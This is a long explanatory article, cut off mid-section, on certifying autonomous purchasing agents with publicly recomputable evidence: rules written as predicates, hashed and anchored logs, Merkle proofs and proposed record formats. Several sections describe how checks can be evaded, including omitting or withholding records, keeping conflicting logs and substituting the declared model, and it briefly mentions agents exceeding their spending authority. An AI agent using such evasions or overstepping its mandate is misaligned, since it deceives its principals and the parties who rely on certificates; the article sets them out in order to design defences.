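# Certifying autonomous software agents with publicly recomputable evidence

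## What a certificate is, and what recomputation changes

An autonomous software agent is a program, usually built on a language model, that takes actions such as making payments or calling other software without a person approving each one. A certificate for an agent states that the agent, or some part of its conduct, meets a written rule. People who rely on a certificate usually have to trust its issuer. Some newer schemes try to reduce that need with publicly recomputable evidence. The agent's operator computes a cryptographic value from the records behind the claim so that later changes can be detected, publishes the records, and lets anyone rerun the check.

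### A purchasing agent with a spending limit

In June 2026 the card network Visa connected its payment system to OpenAI's ChatGPT so that the chatbot could buy products as well as recommend them, potentially at any merchant that accepts Visa. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Visa lets ChatGPT spend your money, promising new guardrails for AI shopping* (2026), a Visa executive gave the example of a customer who asks for wireless headphones under $150, which the agent then finds and buys. Visa promised spending limits, approval steps and approved merchants. The worries are that a customer will overspend, the agent will buy the wrong item, or the customer will later deny having authorised the purchase. Companies are also giving agents the power to spend. In August 2026 the financial technology firm Mercury launched payment cards that belong to the agent itself, according to PYMNTS's *AI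 Agents Just Got Their Own Company Credit Cards* (2026).

A spending limit is about the easiest rule to check, since it takes one comparison between two numbers. But PYMNTS's *AI Agents Put Corporate Card Spending Rules to the Test* (2026) points out that an agent can stay within a card's limit and still exceed its purchasing authority. If a customer tells her agent to buy headphones and it buys a $90 keyboard, the card clears the payment even though the agent has broken her instructions.

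Written authority can be much more detailed than a single limit. *Trust Without Trusting* (Kroehl, 2026) gives a sample for a commerce agent. The agent may place orders with one shop but may not touch the shop's administration pages. It may spend at most 250,000 USDC (a digital currency pegged to the dollar) per transaction, at most twenty times an hour, between 8 a.m. and 8 p.m. Zurich time. It may not pass its authority to another agent, and the authority expires after three months. A computer can check all of these limits against a good enough record of what the agent did. The sample also requires the other party to a deal to score at least 60 on a trust scale, but somebody has to work out that score.

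A merchant who receives an order from Anna's agent has never met Anna or the company that runs the agent. The merchant would like to know that the agent has authority to buy and has kept to its limits so far, and a certificate can provide that evidence. The operator's own logs could too, but the operator can rewrite them and has the most reason to, according to MolTrust's *Trust Without Trusting* (2026), a blog post that shares its title with Kroehl's paper. (MolTrust is Kroehl's company and runs the system he describes, so both texts argue a vendor's case.)

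### The chain of roles behind an ordinary certificate

Certification is much older than software agents and has a settled vocabulary. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), an international standard, defines conformity assessment as showing that something fulfils specified requirements. A supplier who vouches for its own product makes a declaration. Only a third party, independent of the supplier and with no interest in using the product, can issue a certification. Accreditation is a third party's statement that an assessor is competent, impartial and consistent.

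For Anna's agent, a trade association might make the rule that certified agents never exceed their owners' limits (the standard calls such a rule-maker the scheme owner). An audit firm, the assessor, would examine the agent and its logs and issue the certificate. An accreditor would already have examined the audit firm. The company that runs the agent would hold the certificate and show it to merchants. The merchants are the relying parties, meaning that they use the certificate to decide whether to deal with the agent.

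The merchant has to trust each of them for something. The rule may miss the hazard. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US standards agency NIST, gives the example of a coffee pot, which is not made safe by a standard that covers the electrical safety of the cord but ignores the heating element. Similarly, a limit on each purchase does not cap total spending if the agent can make forty purchases in a morning. The merchant must also trust that the assessor is competent and unbiased, and has looked at real evidence. ISO/IEC allow the rule-maker and the assessor to be the same organisation, which leaves one fewer organisation to catch mistakes.

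Accreditation addresses doubts about the assessor by adding another party to trust. Carnahan and Phelps note that accreditation bodies attest to their own compliance with the standard that governs them, although in some systems they also assess one another. Since 1 January 2026, a single organisation has headed the international system, according to the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM) page *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated*. Because the chain of assessors has to end, someone in it must vouch for themselves.

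A certificate holder can change the product after the assessment. Certifiers address this through surveillance, which means repeating checks at intervals, and by suspending or withdrawing certificates. Intervals designed for a factory line are too long for an agent, whose operator can replace the underlying model or rewrite its instructions in an afternoon. If the merchant still loses money, the certificate may not help, because a statement of conformity does not of itself provide contractual or other legal guarantees, as ISO/IEC's standard notes.

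A dispute from March 2026 shows how little a relying party can see. According to IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), an anonymous whistleblower accused Delve, a start-up that automates compliance work, of fabricating evidence for two widely used information-security credentials, SOC 2 and ISO 27001, and of sending customers to audit firms that rubber-stamped the reports. Corporate Compliance Insights reports that the accusers worked from a leaked spreadsheet and said that 493 of the 494 SOC 2 reports they examined were nearly identical. According to The American Bazaar, Delve replied that independent, accredited auditors issue the reports, and that what critics called fake evidence was templates. Whichever side is right, a customer holding one of those reports could not have found out from the report. The reported pattern appeared only when someone compared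 hundreds of them, and IANS warns that liability may fall on the companies that relied on them.

### Four moves that replace the assessor's word

A recomputable scheme lets the relying party do the assessor's checking. This takes four steps, and Anna's agent is again the example.

1. The scheme fixes the rule in advance as a predicate, a rule written so that the same input always gives the same yes or no. "Every payment in the record is at most $150 and goes to a merchant on this list" qualifies. "The agent shops sensibly" does not.
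2. The operator commits to the record. From the file of payments it computes a short value, the commitment, which will no longer match if anyone alters the file. It then anchors the commitment, which means writing it into a public ledger or log so that anyone can later show that it existed by a certain time.
3. The operator publishes the record itself. A commitment is far too short to reconstruct the payments from, so a checker who cannot obtain the file can check nothing. Engineers call this requirement data availability.
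4. Anyone who cares to repeats the check: fetches the file, confirms that it matches the commitment, and runs the predicate over it.

If the file lists payments of $149, $90 and $151, every checker gets the answer no, whatever the operator would prefer.

MolTrust compares the change to video replay in sport. A referee's call once stood because the referee had made it, whereas with replay anyone can watch the same frames and show that a call was wrong. The comparison slightly overstates what the schemes can do, because players do not run the cameras, but the operator of an agent very often writes the log. A commitment shows that the operator has not altered the log since a certain date, but the check still passes if the operator left out a payment before committing. Public records would have made it easy to spot 493 near-identical audit reports, but would not have exposed a single well-invented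 one.

Kroehl has a separate argument for doing without a certifier, which is more about whether the certifier will last than whether it is honest. A named person can leave, lose the keys or act under compulsion. A single ledger can halt, censor entries or split in two. A single running service can be seized or compromised. He would rather rest the claim on conditions that anyone can measure, an idea he borrows from optimistic rollups, which process transactions away from a main blockchain and publish results that any observer can recompute and challenge. This is a good argument against depending on one party for many years, but it also applies to the data, which somebody has to keep available for as long as anyone might want to check it.

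### The cryptographic parts

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces 256 bits. Changing one character of the file produces an unrelated hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same SHA-256 hash. If a file's hash matches one published last year, the file is almost certainly unchanged.

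Digital signatures use a pair of keys. The owner keeps the private key secret and signs a message with it, and anyone with the public key can confirm that the private key signed exactly that message. The signature does not show whether the message is true or whether the right person still controls the private key.

A Merkle tree lets an operator commit to many records at once. The operator hashes each record, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until one value, the root, remains. To show that one payment belongs to a set of a million, the operator supplies about twenty hashes along the path to the root and doesn't have to reveal the other payments.

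A public ledger, such as a blockchain, is a list of entries that anyone can read and that can only be added to, with copies kept on many computers. MolTrust recorded the hash of Kroehl's paper on a blockchain called Base, so a reader can hash the PDF and compare the two. A match shows that the PDF is the file whose hash MolTrust recorded, but not that the paper is right.

A decentralised identifier is a name that its holder can create without a central registrar and that leads to a public key. An agent shows that it controls the name by signing with the matching private key. These names are easy to create, and one person can hold many.

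A verifiable credential is a set of signed statements about somebody or something, in a standard format. A bank might issue one stating that a certain agent may spend up to $150 a purchase until September. A merchant can verify the bank's signature without contacting the bank, but usually has to query a server to find out whether the bank has since revoked the credential. Kroehl's sample authorisation includes an address for this check.

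In Kroehl's system, each agent has a decentralised identifier and a credential that sets out its authority. Records signed by both parties to a deal go into a Merkle tree. A single organisation, MolTrust, anchors the tree's root on Base and runs the registry, which lists the agents the system recognises.

### Attesting, proving and recomputing

There are three ways to support a claim about an agent, and real schemes mix them.

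Somebody can attest to a claim, that is, sign a statement that it is true. The signer may be an auditor, a bank or a device. For example, a trusted execution environment, which is a protected area of a processor, can sign a statement of which program it ran. (ISO/IEC use "attestation" more narrowly, for a statement that follows an assessment.) An attestation is easy to check and can cover nearly anything, including matters of judgement such as whether a firm takes complaints seriously. The relying party has to trust the signer or, if the signer is a device, the maker of its chip.

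A claim can come with a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces a checker that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing the data. Anna's operator could use one to show that a purchase met her terms without disclosing the terms. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández (2026), in *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents*, built a small prototype. On a desktop computer, it took about 350 milliseconds to produce a proof and about 310 to verify one, both including the time to start the program, and each proof occupied 805 bytes. These figures come from one small rule, so they can't be used to predict how time and proof size grow with more complex rules. The checker must still trust that the programmers translated the rule correctly into the form the proof system needs. This prototype's proof system also requires the checker to trust a one-off setup procedure.

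Alternatively, the relying party can recompute the answer, which removes the need to trust anyone else's checking. The checker must have access to the data, which for purchases means exposing what people bought. The computation must also give the same result every time and be small enough to repeat. Comparing payments with a limit easily meets both requirements for the computation, but repeating everything a language model did on the way to a purchase is much harder.

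Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues (2025), in *VET Your Agent*, classify the methods for software in general in a similar way, with compact proofs, trusted hardware, and re-execution by committees or on demand when somebody disputes a result. Re-execution by a committee can easily become attestation, because a merchant who accepts the committee's word that the check passed is relying on an attestation, even if the underlying record is recomputable. The merchant still gains some protection because an outsider could repeat the check and catch a committee that lies, but only if outsiders sometimes do repeat it.

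### Five kinds of evidence

A statement such as "this agent is certified to shop" combines several claims. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández separate five kinds of evidence, each supporting a different claim. The middle column of the table applies them to the headphones.

| Evidence of | In Anna's case | Still open |
|---|---|---|
| Identity: who or what the agent is | The agent signs with the key that belongs to its identifier | Whether Anna gave it any authority |
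| Delegation: what authority a principal passed to it | Anna signed a credential that lets it buy electronics | Whether this purchase fits her terms |
| Authorisation: whether this request satisfies the policy in this context | $149, approved merchant, credential still valid | Whether the agent then placed this order |
| Execution: what the agent actually did | The order and payment that went through | Whether Anna's terms permitted them |
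| Audit: what happened, traced afterwards | The month's orders in sequence | Whatever nobody recorded |

The authors put the gaps as failures of implication. Write $A$ for the agent, $U$ for the user, $\kappa$ for the power she delegates and $q$ for one concrete request. Then

$$\text{AuthN}(A) \not\Rightarrow \text{AuthZ}(q), \qquad \text{Delegate}(U, A, \kappa) \not\Rightarrow \text{AuthZ}(q).$$

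Whether an agent may have what it asks for depends on the target, the circumstances, the version of the policy in force and the time, as well as on which agent is asking and any general power its owner gave it.

Their proposal is a proof that ties together the agent's identity, the exact request, the context, and the fact that the request satisfies the policy. Without the identity, a different agent could reuse the proof. Without the request, a proof made for buying headphones could be used to buy a television. Without the context, an approval given under one set of conditions could be used under another. Without the policy, the proof would not show that the request was permitted. Their prototype covers identity, a committed plan of action and the policy, but not context, and they call the formal model preliminary.

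Even a complete proof of this kind would leave a gap between permission and action, which they write as

$$\text{VerifyAuth}(x, \pi) = 1 \not\Rightarrow q_{\text{exec}} = q_{\text{auth}},$$

where $x$ is the public statement, $\pi$ the proof, $q_{\text{auth}}$ the request that the proof covers and $q_{\text{exec}}$ the one that the agent's software then carries out. The operator makes the proof before the purchase, from a description of the purchase, and nothing in it can constrain what happens next. Circumstances can also change in between, for instance if Anna cancels the authority a second after the check. The authors add that a sound proof of a badly written policy still lets the wrong purchase through, which is the coffee pot again.

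Evidence of execution is vulnerable to tampering by the host, meaning whoever controls the computer on which the agent runs. Grigor and colleagues point out that a host can substitute another model, tamper with inputs or forge outputs, and that knowing who runs a program is different from knowing what the program did. Proof of an action is also not proof of permission. On x402, a protocol for payments between programs, a payment hash proves that a transfer settled. MolTrust observes that the hash does not show whether the agent had authority to pay, and argues for separate records of the authority, the decision and the outcome. That seems right, and it gives a relying party a simple way to test a certificate based only on payment data.

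### Who wants such schemes

Most people who deploy an agent don't need publicly recomputable evidence. A company that wants to limit its own agent can block forbidden actions at its own gateway and read its own logs. Two banks under one regulator can rely on the regulator to demand the records. Recomputation becomes attractive when the parties belong to different organisations, distrust each other and share no supervisor. Kroehl designed the Combined Evidence Protocol for a consortium of equals under a common charter, in which each member wants to verify that the others apply the agreed admission rules.

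Volume is another reason. Kroehl cites a marketplace on which 69,000 bots had carried out 165 million transactions worth a total of $50 million, or about thirty cents each. That is too little to justify commissioning an audit, but a check that a counterparty's software can run itself might be worth its cost.

Large payment firms clearly want certificates that work across organisations. Ant International, Visa and Mastercard are planning a shared framework named Know-Your-Agent, under which an agent registered with one network need not register again with the others, according to Realtid's *Betaljättarnas drag*, a Swedish business report. Each agent would be traceable to a validated operator, cardholder or company, and each network would keep its own approval and risk procedures. The firms have not published a specification or timetable, or settled who is liable for a mistaken purchase. Under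 the plan as reported, networks would accept each other's registrations, but outsiders would have no way to repeat a check. The argument that these parties also need recomputation comes mainly from Kroehl, who has a system to promote.

### Questions to ask of a certificate

A relying party who receives a certificate for an agent, of whatever kind, can work through these in order.

1. What exactly is the rule, who fixed it and when, and can an outsider still obtain the record and repeat the check?
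2. What shows that the agent in question, running the software its operator declared, produced that record?
3. Which facts in the record come from outside it, such as a delivery or a customer's consent, and whose report of them does the scheme accept?
4. Who decides which agents, issuers and relying parties count, and what stops one party from posing as fifty?
5. Has anyone run the whole scheme with real participants, including some who tried to cheat it?
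6. What does a pass imply about the agent's conduct next week, or about harms that the rule leaves out?
7. If the check passes and the purchase was still wrong, who investigates, and who pays?

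## Fixing the rule, committing the record and repeating the check

Suppose Anna now uses her purchasing agent to buy office supplies from one online shop. The agent may spend at most $150 per purchase and make at most three purchases an hour, and it must stay off the shop's administration pages. The agent's operator wants to certify that the agent obeyed these limits. Before a stranger can check this, the operator has to fix the rule, record every action, commit to the record and publish it. Skipping any of these steps either lets the operator cheat or leads honest checkers to different answers.

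### Writing the rule first

Two honest programmers could turn Anna's terms into different programs. One might read three purchases an hour as three between nine and ten o'clock, and the other as three in any sixty minutes. They might also disagree about whether the price includes delivery, or whether an attempt that the operator's software blocked counts towards the limit. The rule's author has to settle these questions before the agent starts work.

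Here is one way to settle it. For each action $i$, let $p_i$ be the page that the agent requests. If the action is a purchase, let $a_i$ be the full price in US cents, including delivery, and let $n_i$ count this purchase together with those the agent completed in the previous sixty minutes. Then

$$\text{permit}(i) = \text{allowed}(p_i) \wedge \neg\,\text{forbidden}(p_i) \wedge \bigl(\text{no purchase} \vee (a_i \le 15000 \wedge n_i \le 3)\bigr),$$

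and the certificate claims that

$$\text{completed}(i) \Rightarrow \text{permit}(i) \quad \text{for every } i.$$

A forbidden attempt doesn't break the claim so long as the operator's software blocked it.

The operator hashes the rule and anchors the hash in a public ledger before the agent's first action. If the operator skips this and later finds a $151 purchase in the log, it can publish a rule with a $160 limit, and every check will pass.

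MolTrust (2026) defines a standard form for such rules, the Agent Authorization Envelope, in version 0.9 of its protocol specification. An envelope has a mandate, which lists the only actions an agent may take, and constraints like those in Kroehl's sample authorisation. If one entry allows an action and another denies it, the action is denied, so Anna can allow everything under `/shop/` and still forbid `/shop/admin/`.

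Even a specification like this leaves room for disagreement. MolTrust's sample envelope has an "autonomous threshold" of 500 USDC and a "step-up threshold" of 2,000. The specification defines the step-up threshold as the amount above which a purchase needs additional verification, but its verification procedure triggers that step above 500. Two programmers following the specification could therefore write software that disagrees about whether a purchase of 1,000 needs more verification. The sample in Kroehl's paper also uses different field names, such as `not_after` for the expiry date where the specification has `expiresAt`, so software that followed the specification strictly would reject the sample for having no expiry date. The paper's sample is only an illustration, but the mismatch shows why a scheme should publish the program that evaluates the rule, along with some test cases, and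 commit to those as well.

The format is still changing. MolTrust's *Publications* page lists version 0.10, from October 2026, as the current specification. Kroehl has separately proposed the envelope to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes internet standards. The latest revision of that proposal, Kroehl's *Agent Authorization Envelope (AAE)* (2026), is an individual submission from September.

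### Eight actions, and one that nobody can evaluate

The table shows a morning's work by Anna's agent. The operator's software is supposed to block whatever the rule denies.

| No. | Time | Request | Outcome | What the rule gives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:02 | `/shop/orders`, $149 | completed | permit |
| 2 | 09:10 | `/shop/prices`, no purchase | completed | permit |
| 3 | 09:20 | `/shop/orders`, $90 | completed | permit |
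| 4 | 09:31 | `/shop/admin/discounts`, no purchase | blocked | deny: forbidden page |
| 5 | 09:45 | `/shop/orders`, $35 | completed | permit: third purchase in the hour |
| 6 | 10:01 | `/shop/orders`, $20 | blocked | deny: fourth purchase in sixty minutes |
| 7 | 10:25 | `/shop/orders`, $151 | completed | deny: over the limit |
| 8 | 10:40 | `/shop/orders`, €80 | blocked | deny: no price in dollars |

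The certificate's claim is false because the agent completed action 7. The definition of an hour matters for action 6. If the limit applied to each clock hour, the rule would have permitted action 6 as the first purchase after ten o'clock.

The operator should also record blocked attempts, because nobody can tell from a log of successes alone whether the blocking ever worked. *The evidence.\* Family* (Msebenzi, 2026), a proposed record format, requires entries for actions that software blocked, a person refused, or an error or timeout interrupted.

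Action 8 is harder because Anna set her limit in dollars, the shop quoted euros, and the rule contains no exchange rate. MolTrust's specification applies default-deny, so the software refuses a purchase when it cannot evaluate a required limit. A program that ignored the currencies would compare 8,000 with 15,000 and allow the purchase. The specification also requires refusal when a required value, such as the price, comes only from the client and the payment system has not confirmed it. If the server that lists revoked authorisations doesn't answer, MolTrust recommends refusing, although a relying party with an explicit policy for such risks may accept the request, log the event and check again within 60 seconds. Refusing means that a server failure also stops agents with valid authorisations. MolTrust argues that acting on a revoked authorisation usually does more harm than a delay, which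 is plausible for large payments but less so for a $20 box of paper.

Default-deny also makes the check harder to repeat. Suppose the revocation server was down at 10:40 and working again the next day. A checker who queries it afterwards gets an answer the operator's software never received. The operator therefore has to store the server's signed answer in the record. If there was no answer, the record can contain only the operator's claim that the server did not respond.

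MolTrust's own evaluator runs in advisory mode, so it signs and records a refusal but does not stop the action. A checker who finds a "deny" verdict in such a record still has to look up whether the action went ahead.

### One form for each record

The operator writes each action as a record in JSON, a common text format for data. Part of record 7 might read `{"amount":15100,"currency":"USD"}`. Another program might put the currency first, add a space, or write the amount as `1.51e4`. The content would be the same but the hash would differ, so an honest checker would conclude that somebody had altered the record.

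RFC 8785, the JSON Canonicalization Scheme, removes this freedom. It sorts the fields by name, drops optional spaces, and prescribes one way to write each number and character. Sorting the fields alone is not enough. *The Vaara Receipt* (Sirkkavaara, 2026), which proposes another format, supplies a test record containing é, Ü, ï and €. RFC 8785 leaves these characters as they are, so a program that replaces é with the escape code `\u00e9` computes a different hash and fails the test.

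A dishonest operator could also write a record that different programs read differently, for example by including the field `amount` twice, once as 14900 and once as 15100. Many JSON readers keep the last value without a warning, so a checker whose software keeps the first would find a lawful purchase where others find a violation. Msebenzi requires checkers to reject duplicate fields before computing any hash. They must also reject numbers that standard 64-bit floating-point arithmetic cannot hold exactly, which include many whole numbers above about nine quadrillion. Payments in ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, can involve numbers this large because a hundredth of one ether is ten quadrillion of its smallest units. Msebenzi admits that his own software does not yet catch all the numbers it should reject.

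### Committing and anchoring

The operator signs and hashes each record. Write $r_i$ for record $i$ in canonical form, $H$ for the hash function and $\|$ for joining two strings. The Merkle tree starts from the eight hashes $h_i = H(r_i)$ and combines them in pairs:

$$h_{12} = H(h_1 \| h_2), \quad h_{1234} = H(h_{12} \| h_{34}), \quad R = H(h_{1234} \| h_{5678}),$$

and likewise for the others. (Real trees also tag records and intermediate values differently, so that nobody can pass off an intermediate value as a record.)

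To show that record 7 belongs to the tree, the operator hands over the record and three hashes: $h_8$, $h_{56}$ and $h_{1234}$. The checker computes $h_7$ from the record and works upwards:

$$h_{78} = H(h_7 \| h_8), \quad h_{5678} = H(h_{56} \| h_{78}), \quad R = H(h_{1234} \| h_{5678}).$$

If the result equals the anchored root, record 7 was in the set. Each doubling of the number of records adds one 32-byte hash to the proof, so a proof for a million records needs twenty hashes, or 640 bytes.

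This small proof shows only that one record is present. Checking the certificate's claim takes all the records, because the claim covers every one of them and the hourly limit depends on what else happened around the same time. Rebuilding a tree over a million records requires about two million hash computations, which a laptop can do in seconds, so the main burden is storing and downloading the data.

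Next the operator anchors the root in a single ledger entry, which covers the whole batch, however large. Until the entry appears, the operator can change any record and sign it again, since it holds the signing key. If it anchors once a day at midnight, it can rewrite that day's purchases at 11 p.m. The times inside the records don't help, because the operator supplies them, and Msebenzi tells checkers not to treat them as evidence of when an action occurred. The ledger shows only that the records existed by the time of the entry. Anchoring more often leaves less time for rewriting but costs more in ledger fees.

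Anyone can write to a public ledger, so the checker must also confirm who made the entry. In MolTrust, checkers compare the sender's address with the account the registry has published as its own.

### Repeating the check

In *Evidential Survivability*, Zwicker (2026) describes verification in three steps: recompute the hash, compare it, and confirm that it appears on the ledger. Verifying a certificate requires a fourth step, running the rule.

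Msebenzi describes a longer procedure of twelve steps, and the order matters in one place. Each record contains a fingerprint of the key that signed it, which the checker compares with the operator's published key before testing the signature. If checkers tested only the signature, someone who broke into the operator's website could replace the published key with their own, and their forged records would pass.

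The procedure ends in one of three results. "Valid" means every check passed. "Invalid" means the checker found a key and the record failed against it. "Unverifiable" means the checker could not complete the computation, for example because the key was unavailable or the records did not link up. Nobody may treat either of the last two as a pass, but they call for different responses, since a missing key might become available later.

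Suppose the operator changes the purchase amount in record 7 from $151 to $149. The results of the checks depend on whether the operator holds the signing key. The table applies when each record also contains the hash of the previous one, as Msebenzi requires.

| Check | Somebody without the key changes record 7 | The operator changes it and signs everything again |
|---|---|---|
| Signature on record 7 | fails | passes |
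| Link from record 8 back to record 7 | fails | passes |
| Recomputed root against the anchored root | fails | fails |
| Anna's spending rule | passes | passes |

Anyone who runs only the rule on the altered records will find no violations. Signatures and links between records expose tampering by outsiders, but the operator can redo both, so only the anchored root exposes tampering by the operator. A merchant who checks only his own sale, record 1, will also miss the change, because his old inclusion proof is still valid against the old root.

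ETHGlobal's *Recomputable Agents* (2026) describes a programming contest project, a web page that runs five checks in the visitor's browser. The checks cover an agent's input, the processing of that input, its output, the ledger entry and the signature. Changing one byte of the input makes four checks fail, while the output check still passes because the output is unchanged. The description comes from the project's own team. It shows that the procedure takes little enough computation to run in a browser, but it does not test what happens when the operator cheats.

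### Three proposed record formats

A designer in 2026 can choose from several proposals for what a record should contain.

| Proposal | What it binds together | What its author disclaims |
|---|---|---|
| Vaara Receipt (Sirkkavaara) | A decision to allow or refuse an action, the policy and reason, a hash of the evidence, and optionally a time stamp; a linked receipt adds the outcome | That a missing receipt means nothing happened; that it covers calls which bypass the checkpoint |
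| `evidence.*` (Msebenzi) | The tool, hashes of its inputs and usually its result, the decision, the outcome, the signer's key and the place in the sequence | Which model or software acted; that the result was correct, useful or safe; that goods arrived; that the signer is independent |
| Observation Commitment Protocol, OCP (Zwicker) | The hash of some data and a ledger entry | That the data are true; that anyone authorised the action; that a decision was correct; that the data remain available |

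None of these is an adopted standard. The Vaara Receipt and `evidence.*` are individual Internet-Drafts, which anyone may submit to the IETF and which expire after at most six months. Both carry the IETF's standard warning that they should be cited only as work in progress. OCP is a proposal to the Ethereum developer community. According to a comment below Zwicker's article, it now has a number, ERC-8281, and is waiting for editors to review it.

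The formats differ in what they record. OCP is adequate for anchoring the root but has no fields for prices or permissions. The Vaara Receipt fits best where a checkpoint approves or refuses each purchase, because it preserves each refusal and the reason for it. Msebenzi's format describes the action itself more fully. He intended one of its fields to link each action to the approval that preceded it, but in his current software that field refers only to its own record. A designer who wants that link today would have to build it or use Vaara's paired receipts.

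Two options in the Vaara Receipt would undermine a public scheme. One is a signing method that uses a secret shared by signer and checker, so only people who hold the secret can verify the receipt. The other lets the operator run its own time-stamping service and so vouch for its own dates. Sirkkavaara's June draft listed a public ledger as one way to fix the time of a receipt. The August revision names only time-stamping services, although a scheme may register other methods. A public scheme should prohibit shared secrets and require a method of fixing the time that the operator doesn't control.

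Both parties to a deal sign MolTrust's interaction proofs, but the specification prohibits financial amounts in the data that the parties hash. This matters for Anna because nobody can check a spending limit from these proofs alone. The operator would need a separate record of prices.

### Actions that never reached the record

None of these checks exposes an operator that leaves the $151 purchase out of the record before anchoring.

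Sequence numbers make it harder to hide an omission. In Sirkkavaara's design, each receipt carries its position and a signed running count of the receipts so far. If the operator drops receipt 7 and publishes receipt 8, the gap is obvious. If it drops both, the remaining six look like a complete set. A closing record that gives the total as eight would expose this, unless the operator withholds it too. Sirkkavaara concedes that the remaining receipts then contain no trace of the omission, and he proposes an outside time stamp on the running count. Msebenzi's format has the same problem. He claims too much when he makes it a condition of the format that checkers can detect the removal of any record from the records alone, because his closing record is optional, and without it a chain that has lost its end still links up correctly.

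Numbering reveals a missing record only if the record had a number before it disappeared. If the agent can reach the shop by a route that bypasses the recorder, the purchase never gets a number. Sirkkavaara's receipts can state which checkpoint they cover, so readers know the claim covers nothing beyond it. The recording software can also fail. Msebenzi requires operators to report any failure to record, because nobody can later distinguish a lost record from an action that never happened. Some operators withhold an action's result from the agent until the record exists.

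The other remedy is to involve somebody who would notice a missing entry. Under MolTrust's procedure, the agent that opened the deal signs first, and the other party then signs the record together with that signature. The shop then has its own copy of the $151 sale and can produce it if the operator's file has no entry for it. This works only if the action has a counterparty who isn't part of the deception. Shops may also not bother to sign. If the other party doesn't respond within a reasonable time, with a suggested minimum of five minutes, MolTrust accepts the record with one signature but gives it less weight in its trust scores. For purchases, I would trust a comparison with the payment provider's statement more, because that statement exists whether or not the shop cooperates.

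### Withheld data and conflicting versions

An operator can anchor a root and then refuse to hand over the file. The roots of damning and innocent records look alike, so a checker who is refused the file cannot tell what it contains. The refusal is also hard to prove, because the operator can claim that it sent the file and the checker's connection failed.

The remedy is to have independent parties hold copies from the start, and to treat a certificate as lapsed when nobody can supply the data. The contest project puts its evidence in a decentralised storage network, then fetches it back and hashes it again. Its team describes the storing as "best-effort", which would not be enough for a certificate. Somebody also has to decide how long the copies last. MolTrust recommends deleting its off-ledger records of agents' behaviour after at most five years, unless the law requires otherwise. The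 anchored hashes stay on the ledger after that with nothing left to compare them to. (Personal data raise a separate conflict between permanence and erasure, which the Combined Evidence Protocol tries to resolve.)

An operator can also keep two conflicting records. It can show Anna one in which action 7 cost $149 and show the shop another in which it cost $151, each with valid signatures and links. Msebenzi acknowledges that nobody who holds only one of the records can detect this. Anchoring helps only partly, because the operator can anchor both roots on the same ledger and direct Anna to one entry and the shop to the other. A scheme therefore needs a rule that each agent has one root per period, and checkers need to search the operator's account for a second root.

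Readers of a growing log can compare what the operator has shown them, which engineers call gossip. Anna's software and the shop's software exchange the latest root each has seen and the number of records it covers. If the numbers match but the roots differ, the operator has shown them different records, and its signatures on both roots prove it. If one log is longer, the operator must supply a short proof that it begins with the shorter one. An operator who can keep the readers from contacting each other can continue to deceive both.

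### Values that can be guessed

Publishing hashes in place of prices does not keep Anna's prices private, because anyone can guess a short or predictable value and check the guess against its hash. There are only 15,000 possible prices in whole cents up to $150, and a computer can hash all of them in well under a second and see which one matches. Sirkkavaara and MolTrust both warn about this. Zwicker writes that an anchored hash reveals nothing about the data behind it, which is wrong for values like these.

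The solution is a salt, a long random value that the operator adds to the data before hashing. With a 128-bit salt, nobody can try all the combinations. The operator gives the salt to the people entitled to check the price. Each record needs its own salt. Otherwise, two identical purchases would have identical hashes, and an observer could see that Anna bought the same thing twice.

Salting also limits who can repeat the check. Without the prices and the salts, the public can confirm that the record hasn't changed but cannot check the prices against the spending limit. The operator has to choose between publishing the prices, restricting the check to a few people, and adding a zero-knowledge proof that each hidden price is within the limit.

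### Publication does not make anyone look

Websites have had a public record of this kind for years. When a browser connects to a site, the site presents a certificate that ties its name or address to a key. If a company issues a certificate to the wrong person, that person can impersonate the site. Certificate Transparency addresses this with public logs, built as Merkle trees, where anyone can look up issued certificates. Major browsers reject certificates without evidence that they were logged. A log does not prevent a company from issuing a bad certificate, so the system depends on site owners or their monitoring services to notice it.

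In September 2025, the internet company Cloudflare disclosed that this had failed for 1.1.1.1, a well-known address where it runs a public service that translates website names into network addresses. According to Cloudflare's report, *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025), an issuer named Fina CA created twelve certificates for the address without permission between February 2024 and August 2025. Fina said they were for internal testing, and Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had misused them. To exploit them, an attacker would have needed the matching private key, a way to intercept traffic, and victims whose software trusted Fina.

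Cloudflare was about as well placed as anyone to notice the problem, because it runs a Certificate Transparency log and offers its customers alerts about new certificates. But it learned of the problem from outsiders, about a year and a half after the first certificate was issued. Its alerts did not cover certificates for IP addresses, its filters could not cope with the number of certificates it manages, and it had not switched on alerts for all of its domains because of the noise.

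The logs made the discovery possible and showed everyone how many certificates Fina had issued and when. But Cloudflare had an obvious interest in protecting its own address, while a shop that has sold Anna a $35 box of pens has little reason to download and check her agent's records. A scheme for agents should therefore specify who will run the check, how often, and who will pay them, and it should send alerts only when something fails. The designer can also test the monitoring by having a test agent occasionally make a $151 purchase and counting the days until somebody reports it.

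## Checking that the agent ran as claimed

Anna's operator has declared that a particular language model, with particular instructions and tools, chooses her purchases. The log matches this declaration, and its root is on the ledger. But the operator could have run a cheaper model under the declared model's name, or an employee could have picked the headphones and typed in the order. Grigor and colleagues cite developers who impersonated their own agents for financial gain.

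A merchant doesn't always need to know whether the agent ran as claimed. A $149 payment is within a $150 limit whoever or whatever chose it. But the merchant does need to know when the certificate's claim depends on the software, such as a claim that a tested model makes the decisions, or that nobody at the operator steers customers towards shops that pay commission.

The declaration has to cover the tools as well as the model, because an agent that gains a web browser can do things its assessor never considered. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (Zhou, 2026) puts a hash of the agent's tools into its certificate, so adding a tool invalidates the certificate until somebody authorises the change. If a tool's code is secret, the hash covers only its public description, so the supplier can change the code without changing the hash.

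An outsider can check the declaration by running the software again, either for every action or only for a sample and for disputed actions. The outsider can instead check a proof of the computation or a signed statement from the processor.

### Why the same input can give different output

To repeat a run, the checker needs the model's weights (the numbers that training produced), the full input, the settings and every tool result. The tool results have to come from the record, since the shop's prices will have changed by the time anyone checks.

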